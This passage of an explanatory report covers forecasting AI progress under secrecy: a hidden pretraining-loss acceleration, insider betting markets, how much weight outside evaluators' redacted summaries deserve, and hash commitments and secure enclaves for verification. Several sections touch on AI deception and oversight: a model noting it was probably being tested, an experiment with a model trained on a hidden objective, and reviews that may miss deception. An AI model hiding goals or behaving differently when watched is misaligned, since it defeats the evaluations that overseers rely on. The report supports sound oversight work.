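### A trend that outsiders could not see

In November 2026, outsiders learned that they had been missing a change in one of the basic measures of AI progress. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen before:

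loss = average of −log(probability given to the correct next piece of text)

If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely options.

OpenAI published its record of this measure, calculated on its own code, on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

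If the faster rate lasted ten months, the loss fell as much in those months as it would have in almost six years at the old rate. An outsider who correctly estimated the 2022–2025 trend and extended it to November would have underestimated progress on this measure by about five years.

Public evidence gave some warning that progress was speeding up, but it suggested a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on several public measures, starting around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Another public index showed no acceleration. Some commentators thought pretraining had slowed down, which was reasonable given what they could see.

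A lower loss doesn't imply a matching gain in any particular skill, and OpenAI's code is only one kind of text. OpenAI also chose to release the record, which a company whose loss had stopped improving would have had less reason to do. Its acceleration is therefore weak evidence about its competitors. Even so, the forecast clearly went wrong because the data was private. A more careful analysis of public benchmarks could not have revealed OpenAI's figures. In October, an outsider could at best have given some probability to a hidden change in the trend and made long-range forecasts less certain as a result.

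### Questions whose answers already exist

Somebody inside an AI company often already knows the answer to a question that outsiders are trying to forecast. For example, AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* used careful guesswork to try to work out which of the company's models were modified versions of which others. OpenAI's staff knew the answer and kept it secret. By contrast, nobody in 2013 knew whether a particular government would fall the following year, though some people had better clues than others.

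We can calculate how much difference this makes. Suppose an outsider gives an event a probability of p, and an insider who has seen the secret evidence gives it q. If both are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time, then q is equal to p on average. The outsider's expected Brier score is p(1 − p) and the insider's is the average of q(1 − q). The gap between them is:

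p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q) = average of q² − p² = variance of q

So a secret is worth as much as it would make a forecaster's probability vary. In these invented examples, the outsider always starts at 20%:

| Question | What the insider has seen | Insider's probability | Outsider's expected score | Insider's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a government fall this year? | Some intercepts | 10% or 30%, equally often | 0.16 | 0.15 |
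| Will a company release a model by March? | A plan that may slip | 80% one time in five, otherwise 5% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Has a private model already passed a test? | The result | 100% one time in five, otherwise 0% | 0.16 | 0 |

A good method of combining public forecasts could easily make up for a disadvantage of 0.01, but it would be very unlikely to make up for one of 0.16. The near-tie between the public and classified markets is therefore encouraging for people who forecast elections and wars, but it should give little reassurance to anyone forecasting what a company's unreleased model can do.

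Knowledge of the field may also matter more in AI. The review by technicalities and colleagues suggested, with only 40% confidence, broadening the search beyond generalists to include machine-learning professionals who like forecasting.

Forecasters also don't know exactly how far private models are ahead of public ones. Outside observers sometimes guess about six months, and the two-month gap for Mythos is only a minimum. But a forecaster doesn't need an exact figure. Suppose public models are equally likely to reach some milestone in any of the next 24 months. If private models are six months ahead, there is a 6 in 24 chance, or 25%, that one of them has reached it already. If the lag is equally likely to be two months or ten, the answer is still 25%, the average of 2 in 24 and 10 in 24. The serious mistake is to ignore the lag and answer 0%. A forecast should also state whether it covers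 private models or only public ones, since they can reach the same milestone many months apart.

### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

Prediction markets could reveal some private knowledge. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company releases a model by the end of March, and it costs 20 cents. An employee who has seen the plan and thinks the chance is 80% can expect to make 60 cents on each contract. Buying them pushes the price up, and everyone else learns something about the plan without seeing it. The legal scholar Henry Manne defended insider trading in company shares on similar grounds in 1966, arguing that it moves prices towards their correct level sooner.

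Outsiders learn more from trades when a larger share of the traders are insiders. Suppose a contract starts at 50%, and one trader in ten knows the answer while the rest buy or sell at random. Each trader then has a 55% chance of buying if the event will happen and a 45% chance if it won't, so each purchase has a likelihood ratio of 55 / 45, or about 1.2. Five more purchases than sales would raise the probability to 73%. If half of the traders were insiders, the ratio would be 3, and two more purchases than sales would raise the probability to 90%.

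The other traders pay for this, because sellers protect themselves from insiders by charging more, as Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985. In the example, the contract is worth 50 cents to someone with no inside knowledge, but a seller has to ask for 55 cents when one trader in ten is an insider and 75 cents when half are. Ordinary traders lose money on average, so they have good reason to leave. If they do, insiders have nobody to bet against and can't make a profit, and the price stops reflecting what they know.

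Insiders can also influence the outcomes they bet on. An engineer who had bet against a March release could find reasons to delay it, and someone who had bet on a safety failure would profit from one. Objections to profiting from harm have ended such schemes before. Mandel recalls that the US Defense Department's research agency planned a Policy Analysis Market for betting on political events in the Middle East, but cancelled it a day after announcing it. Market prices could also reveal hazardous information, though a price of 80 cents helps an attacker far less than a description of the method would.

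The bigger weakness of prediction markets for forecasting AI risk is that someone has to be able to settle the bets. Release dates are easy to settle, and insiders know a lot about them, but they are among the less important things to forecast. A contract on whether a company has hidden an alarming test result might never pay out, because nobody would publish the answer, so an employee who knew about the result would have no reason to buy it. Outsiders would also struggle to interpret a sudden change in price, which could come from an insider, a rumour or one rich enthusiast.

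Letting employees bet money on their employers' secrets therefore doesn't seem worth the drawbacks. A company could get most of the benefit by asking its staff for anonymous probability estimates and publishing the combined figure. Weighted polls did better than markets in the tournament, and they don't depend on having many traders. Before the first poll, the company would have to commit to publishing every result. Otherwise it could choose which ones to publish, as it can with its test scores.

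## How much weight does a trusted intermediary's summary deserve?

A poll of a company's own staff still requires outsiders to trust the company. The usual alternative is a trusted intermediary, a person or body that sees the confidential evidence and reports a conclusion to people who can't. Forecasters can treat the report like any other evidence, by asking how likely the intermediary would be to write the same report if the truth were different. The answer depends mostly on what the intermediary saw and what its contract let it publish.

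### Who sees the evidence

| Intermediary | What it sees | Who chooses and pays it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models, often before release, if developers agree | The British government pays, and developers decide on access | Some of its own reports, and short summaries in developers' release documents |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models that developers share, and any model that anyone can download | The US government pays, and developers decide on access to private models | Selected evaluations |
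| METR | Models, internal reports and, at Anthropic, company data and staff | Developers invite it, and donors fund it | Its own reports, after any redactions |
| Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people | Unreleased models, sometimes for only a few days | Developers invite it | Research papers, and summaries in developers' release documents |
| Commercial auditors, such as Accenture | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the company under review | Whatever the contract allows |
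| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities that its members report to each other | Its member companies | General guidance, but not the shared reports |

The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in 2025. It may help one company learn from another's discovery, but it gives forecasters almost no information they can use.

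The two government institutes have the most secure funding, since a developer that dislikes their findings can't cut it. But they mostly depend on developers for access to unreleased models. CAISI doesn't need permission to test models that can be downloaded, and in 2025 it published an unflattering evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

METR had the deepest access that any outside group has publicly described. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026, and did about as much work as 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

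These bodies are more connected than they appear in the table. METR has also received model access from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with the UK institute, and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

### Levels of access and assurance

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gave to possible next words. White-box access covers everything inside the model and lets testers retrain it.

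Black-box testers can miss a dangerous ability because the model's safeguards block the answer that would reveal it. A developer can reduce this problem by lending them a version that doesn't refuse requests. Deeper access helps testers find more, but it also increases the risk of leaks and misuse. For example, a rival could use the model's word probabilities to work out its size, and a malicious tester could use the version without refusals to plan a cyberattack.

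The paper combines access to the model with information from the developer to give three proposed levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the result |

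The weight a summary deserves also depends on how long the reviewers had. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues note that some reviews last more than 20 working days, which leaves time to design new tests and rerun those that went wrong.

Brundage and colleagues grade the whole audit with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They consider AAL-1 the best current practice and recommend it as the baseline. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for a particular system. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires auditors to see more private information and look more broadly at the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

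Forecasters can't assume that any current review would catch a company that set out to deceive its reviewers. METR acknowledged this about its early work with Anthropic, when it had to take many of the company's answers on trust. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo and other groups that would benefit from more demand for audits, but admitting that reviews can miss deception does little to help those groups sell them.

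Some questions also can't be answered through any level of model access. Even with white-box access, METR would have needed the interviews and company data to learn how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that an unreleased model is seriously dangerous, and a reviewer then reports "no serious concern". The reviewer reports this for 90% of safe models. It gives the same report for 30% of dangerous models if it has shallow access, and for 5% if it has deep access. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such models.

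| | Shallow access | Deep access |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 200 | 200 |
| Dangerous models with a clean report | 60 | 10 |
| Safe models | 800 | 800 |
| Safe models with a clean report | 720 | 720 |
| Chance of danger after a clean report | 60 / 780 = 7.7% | 10 / 730 = 1.4% |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 140 / 220 = 64% | 190 / 270 = 70% |

The likelihood ratio of a clean report is 0.30 / 0.90, or one third, if the reviewer had shallow access, and 0.05 / 0.90, or one eighteenth, if the reviewer had deep access. The same clean report therefore leaves more than five times as much risk in the first case. A warning is almost equally strong evidence from either reviewer, because its strength depends mostly on how often the reviewer raises false alarms, which is the same for both. Forecasters therefore need to ask about the reviewer's access mainly when the report is clean.

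If the reviewer doesn't disclose its access and the two levels are equally likely, the forecaster should average the miss rates, which gives 17.5% and a posterior of 4.6%.

Nobody knows how often reviewers of AI systems miss problems, but one experiment suggests that access makes a large difference. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data found it, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. Four teams are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but developers could repeat the exercise with outside reviewers and publish the results.

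### Contract terms that change the message

Companies usually see a review before publication. This lets them correct mistakes and remove secrets, but it also gives them a chance to argue for gentler wording. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that they made minor changes to their October review after Anthropic commented on it, and that they did not change their conclusions.

Even occasional softening would make a clean report much less reliable. Suppose that one time in five, the reviewer with deep access gives in to pressure and changes a warning to "no serious concern". The reviewer's effective miss rate rises from 5% to 24%, and the rate of clean reports for safe models rises from 90% to 92%. The chance of danger after a clean report is then 6.1% instead of 1.4%, which removes most of the benefit of deep access.

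A right to redact does less harm than a right to veto, provided that reviewers can disclose the cuts. METR's terms with Anthropic moved in this direction during 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. Under the newer arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can still require cuts to certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

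Reuters reported that companies and evaluators had also discussed having lab employees watch the visiting teams, and barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. The companies have some reason to fear leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and had probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching, and an evaluator confined to one lab can't compare it with others and has more to lose if that lab ends the arrangement.

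Deadlines can make reviewers miss more, and a slow review can be out of date when it appears. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading labs release a new model about every two months. METR published its judgment of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, 113 days later. A forecaster should apply that judgment only to those models, not to whatever the company is running now. Brundage and colleagues suggest that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold.

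The most useful term for forecasters may be the reviewer's right to report that access was inadequate. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass a review by withholding information. Suppose the reviewer with shallow access reports this finding for 20% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, all of which would otherwise have received clean reports. The reviewer now gives clean reports to 10% of dangerous models and 70% of safe ones. The chance of danger after a clean report falls from 7.7% to 3.4%, although the reviewer has seen no additional evidence. After a finding of insufficient evidence, the forecaster's estimate stays at 20%.

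Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 briefly in January 2026 but gave no formal assessment. It found nothing egregious, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested, and Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's real behaviour without much more work. If Apollo had been forced to choose between a pass and a fail, the public would probably have read that the model passed.

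### Reading a redacted report

METR's November assessment was heavily redacted but still included numerical estimates. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR based its estimate partly on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4.

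Readers can argue about that fall without seeing any confidential evidence. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Readers are much less able to assess METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, because Anthropic cut most of the key evidence. But METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what kinds of evidence are missing.

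Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had moved many people towards expecting powerful AI sooner. How far it should have moved them depends on what they believed before. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, it alone would have multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.8. That roughly agrees with Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. People who had believed that statement should have updated only a little, while those who had dismissed it as marketing had reason to update much more.

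Redactions matter less when they cover only supporting detail. METR's Sato listed the cuts to its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. None affected METR's conclusions, so a reader could treat the published version as nearly complete.

An intermediary can also check whether a company's redactions are misleading, which the public can't do, and can report the answer without revealing any of the missing text. METR read Anthropic's draft both with and without redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also covered the cuts that Anthropic was making for the public version.

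Anthropic argued in February 2026 that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. A forecaster who had lowered an estimate because of the company's argument should have undone most of that change, but had no reason to go above the original figure, because METR did not find that the risk was high. METR (2026) published both its original review and a second one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, and recommended the original.

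Companies' own reports contain bad news too. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the report a moderately positive update overall, on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

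An embarrassing admission in a company's report makes it more plausible that the report omits nothing serious, because a company that hid all its failures would have hidden that one. But a company might admit a failure it has already fixed and keep quiet about one it hasn't. METR's reviewers saw the private versions of the sections on automated research and misalignment. Their review gives readers some protection against serious omissions on those two subjects, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the report.

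### When two reviewers are one witness

Two clean reports are much stronger evidence than one if the reviewers worked independently. With shallow access, each report has a likelihood ratio of one third, so together they have a ratio of one ninth. The forecaster's odds of danger fall from 1:4 to 1:36, which lowers the probability from 20% to 2.7%.

Now suppose both reviewers relied on the same company briefing, and that the briefing leaves out the crucial evidence for 25% of dangerous models. Both reviewers will miss all of those. If each independently misses one in fifteen of the remaining dangerous models, each still has an overall miss rate of 30%. But the chance that both miss a dangerous model is:

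0.25 + 0.75 × (1/15)² = 25.3%

If two independent reviewers each had a 30% chance of clearing an unsafe model and a 90% chance of clearing a safe one, the chance that both would clear an unsafe model would be 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%. The chance that both would clear a safe model would be 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%.

| How the reviewers worked | Chance of danger after their clean reports |
|---|---|
| One reviewer with shallow access | 7.7% |
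| Two who relied on the same briefing | 7.3% |
| Two who worked independently | 2.7% |
| One reviewer with deep access | 1.4% |

The second reviewer adds almost nothing, although each reviewer is as accurate as before. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would make the forecaster nearly three times too confident. A single deep review would help more than two independent shallow ones.

The number of institutions named on a report can overstate how many independently checked its results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines three joint tests by an international network of ten government AI institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute helped design tasks for one test and translated and annotated data, but there is no record that it ran any models. Its work may have improved the test, but a forecaster shouldn't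 count each participating institute as a separate confirmation of the results.

METR's two reports of 5 November came from the same visit and largely the same private data. Anthropic has since told a British parliamentary committee that it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions about the company's research speed (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). This suggests that METR didn't misread the data, but it doesn't show that the data was complete, since Anthropic supplied it.

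Having a second reviewer who gathers evidence differently from the first matters more than having one from a different organisation. For example, one reviewer could test the model while the other interviews staff.

### A precedent from aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

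The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. Pilots, controllers and others now write to NASA, whose analysts remove identifying details, send out alerts about hazards and add reports to a public database. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

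The AI industry could copy the separation between the body that receives reports of failures and the body that punishes them. Similarly, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators pool anonymous findings about recurring failures. The Frontier Model Forum already lets companies warn each other, which might prevent a repeat of the United case, but it has no public database like NASA's.

Anonymity would be much harder to achieve in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a description of an unusual failure might identify one of them. Pilots also report their own mistakes, while an AI researcher would often be breaching an NDA by reporting an employer's secrets. And while knowing that an approach chart is confusing makes pilots safer, a detailed report on how a model bypassed its safeguards could help someone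 do it again.

Aviation crashes are hard to hide, and investigators can learn from them which hazards voluntary reports missed. A dangerous ability in a private model may leave no such trace. NASA also warns against using the number of voluntary reports to estimate how common a problem is, so forecasters could learn from a similar system for AI what kinds of failure occur, but not how often.

### Capture, access and vague words

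Companies choose most of their evaluators, so an evaluator that wants more work has a reason to please them. Kalkar and colleagues warn of an ideological "monoculture", because many evaluators share professional circles and ideas about AI risk with the people they evaluate. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some critics attack evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe.

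A reviewer that wants to please the company would miss more dangers, so its clean reports would deserve less weight. A reviewer inclined to alarm would miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms, so its clean reports would deserve more weight and its warnings less.

A reviewer's best defence against a charge of capture is a record of unwelcome findings. A clean report is worthless if the reviewer would give one to every model. METR's criticism of the February report shows that METR would not. Apollo also advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and Anthropic published that advice. But forecasters see only the criticism that was published, and can't tell how much more the reviewers would have written if criticism carried no risk for them.

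Kalkar and colleagues would go further and take the choice of reviewers away from the companies. Every company would pay into a shared fund, and an independent administrator would assign the reviewers and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found. This would relieve most of the financial pressure on reviewers, but the fund doesn't exist yet. Some evaluators already work without payment from the company they evaluate, as METR does with Anthropic.

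For a reviewer, access to a company's systems is harder to replace than money. Adan and colleagues describe how researchers who depend on that access can feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even if nobody censors them. Publicity gives them some protection, because a company that dropped a reviewer straight after a critical report would look as if it had something to hide. This works only if the public already knew about the review, so companies should announce reviews when they begin. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, which should make it harder for them to refuse a review altogether.

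Even so, outsiders have little chance to check the reviewer. When the same parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in METR's assessment, Anthropic refused to supply the redacted material because it was commercially sensitive. In the letter of 4 December, White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Brundage and colleagues suggest an official "auditor of auditors", which could hold reviewers to account and withdraw their accreditation. That would be an improvement, but the public would have to trust this auditor as well as the reviewer.

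Good access also doesn't guarantee a good test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has argued that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

The easiest problem to fix is vague wording. "Low", "very low" and "no serious concern" can mean very different probabilities to different readers. In Stastny and Lehner's study, analysts sometimes differed by 50 percentage points or more over the probability implied by the same intelligence report. A reviewer could write "we think there is a 3% chance that this model could do X, and we would have had about an 80% chance of noticing if it could". Neither number would help a competitor or an attacker. Anthropic's redactions did not remove METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up or its range of 1.3 to 3. If reviewers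 regularly published probabilities like these, forecasters could eventually compare them with what happened and replace the invented miss rates above with real ones.

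## Can a claim be checked without revealing the evidence?

Forecasters have to trust reviewers who publish probabilities, at least until those reviewers have a track record. For some claims, forecasters can rely on mathematics or computer hardware instead.

| Tool | What it shows | What it leaves open | Trials on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Someone had this exact text by a certain date | Whether the text is true | Yes, for flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found |
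| Secure enclave with attestation | An agreed program got this result from a private model and private questions | Whether the test was a good one | Two, both on a small Google model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated computation on hidden inputs gave this result | Whether the program checks the right thing | None, only small open models |
| Tiered access | Vetted experts can examine the data | Almost everything, for people without access | None |

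### Hash commitments

A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. To make a commitment, someone adds a long random value to a text and publishes only the code:

commitment = H(text + random value)

Later they publish the text and the random value, and anyone can recompute the code to check that it matches.

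Galileo did something similar in 1610, when he sent other astronomers a scrambled sentence about Saturn to establish that he had made a discovery. Kepler unscrambled it into a claim that Mars had two moons. An anagram can have several readings, so it doesn't tie its author to one of them. A good hash function avoids this problem because nobody can find a second text that gives the same code.

Carlini and colleagues published codes like these in April 2026 for unpatched flaws and exploits that they could describe only in outline. They promised to replace each code with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw. They made the 224-bit codes with SHA-3, a standard hash function. Recovering an unguessable document from its code would take around 2^224 attempts. A publisher could cheat more easily by preparing two documents in advance and searching for versions of them that share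 a code, but that would still take about 2^112 attempts, or more than 100 million years at a billion billion attempts a second.

The codes did nothing to show that the flaws were real, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the files "could be empty". A company that had found no flaws could have published codes just as convincing as those from a company that had found thousands, so the codes alone had a likelihood ratio of about 1. The promise to reveal the files was better evidence, because a bluff would have become obvious within months. A hash published without a date for revealing the file behind it deserves very little weight.

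Anthropic's ledger now covers every flaw the company has reported or plans to report. On 2 November it held 7,349 codes, compared with 5,087 reported flaws. The other codes presumably belong to findings that Anthropic has yet to report or has withdrawn. The ledger is weak evidence of when Anthropic had a finding, because the "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or listed the code. A forecaster can get better evidence from the earliest independent copy of the ledger that contains the code, for example in a web archive.

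### A secret that people could guess

In late November 2026, many people knew about an unpublished Anthropic paper on breaking encryption with quantum computers. One of them, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono then used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to recover the title by guessing plausible ones and checking them against the hash. Anthropic released the paper on 30 November, the date on Pearl's (2026) article, *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*.

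The hash function worked perfectly, but research titles are predictable enough to guess. Suppose a guesser knows the subject but is unsure about ten details of the wording, each with ten options. A computer that tests a billion titles a second would get through all ten billion possibilities in ten seconds. Adding a random 256-bit value to the title before hashing would have multiplied the possibilities by about 10^77.

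Many facts that forecasters want are even easier to guess. There are only 101 whole-number percentages, and two possible answers to whether a model passed a test. A developer that hashed "the model scored 87%" without a random value would in effect have published the score. Carlini and colleagues don't mention a random value in their explanation either, but nobody is likely to guess a long technical document word for word.

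DeBono's match showed that Hoskinson had known the title, which was all Hoskinson had set out to prove. It was not evidence that the paper's result was correct.

### Opening only the right answer

People can also cheat by making many commitments and opening only the one that turns out to be right. Suppose an anonymous account claims to have a source inside an AI company, and a forecaster gives this a 10% chance of being true. The account posts a hash. After the company releases its next model, the account opens the hash, revealing the correct release week. If there were 20 plausible weeks, someone without a source had a 5% chance of being right, while someone with a good source was almost certain to be. The likelihood ratio is about 20, which raises the forecaster's probability from 10% to about 69%.

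But an impostor could have posted 20 hashes, one for each week, and opened only the correct one. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the forecaster should stay at 10%. In general, if the account posted k hashes for k different weeks, the ratio is:

likelihood ratio = 1 / (k / 20) = 20 / k

With five hashes, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 31%.

The forecaster needs to know k to make this correction. Anyone who wants credit for a commitment should therefore keep one numbered list of all their commitments and promise to open every one by a set date, including the wrong ones. Someone could still keep several lists under different names, so this works better for companies than for anonymous accounts.

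Anthropic's ledger follows part of this advice. If the company withdraws a commitment, the code and date stay on the list, marked as withdrawn, so the total can't shrink unnoticed. But the company doesn't have to reveal the text, so outsiders can't tell whether an entry withdrawn early was a duplicate, a false alarm or something embarrassing.

Developers could use the same method for safety tests. Before testing a model, a company could publish one hash for each test it planned. If it published 12 hashes and its release report described nine tests, outsiders would know that three were missing, though not what they were about. Publishing the hashes would take almost no effort and would make a company's silence much easier to interpret. The method would still depend on the company registering every test, because an unregistered test would leave no hash.

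### Secure enclaves

A hash can't show that a test result is true. Checking that requires running the test, and usually one side has to expose something valuable to do so. If evaluators send their questions to a developer's model in the normal way, the developer can read them, and later models may train on them by accident. If the developer instead hands over the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, someone could steal them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) cites national security as well as commercial reasons for guarding weights, perhaps even from some of a developer's own staff.

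*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Using questions that no developer has seen is one of the few reliable ways to avoid this problem.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look inside. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it creates at the start and destroys at the end. The manufacturer also builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip makes a signature that nobody else can forge. In attestation, the chip signs a hash of the software it is running, so that people elsewhere can check what will happen to their data before they send it. A test then works like this:

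1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company.
2. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, and signs the results.
3. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
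5. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it, and shuts down.

Step 5 is awkward if the code contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out, so hidden code can't copy the questions or the model elsewhere.

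OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, first tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for the real secrets. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and the rest was spent proposing, reviewing and approving the test.

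*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that outside researchers used OpenMined's software to study private viewing data from Dailymotion, a French video platform, without seeing the data. NIST, the US standards agency, is now working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

### The Gemini trial

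The first trials with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in an enclave. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two tests. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, used questions from the industry group MLCommons that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

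The technical report is more cautious than Isaac and colleagues, who wrote that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". According to the report, an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. In this trial, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, and its services signed and checked the attestation. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check that it matched the published source.

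Google therefore had much better protection than AVERI did. That doesn't mean Google looked at the questions, and it would have had little to gain from cheating in a trial of a small model. But a government that wants to test a model with classified questions about nuclear weapons should insist on a different cloud company and a different verifier.

The technical report gives no test scores, so outsiders learned that such a test is possible but not how the model performed. The trial also provides little evidence of how much extra computing such a test requires. The report's figure of less than 5% comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chips, and dates from 2023. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

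Larger models will be harder to test. This one ran on a single NVIDIA chip, while the biggest models have trillions of parameters and need many chips. According to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

### What a verified result is worth

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A test detects 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If a company that failed the test would falsely report a pass half of the time, the chance that a dangerous model gets a reported pass is:

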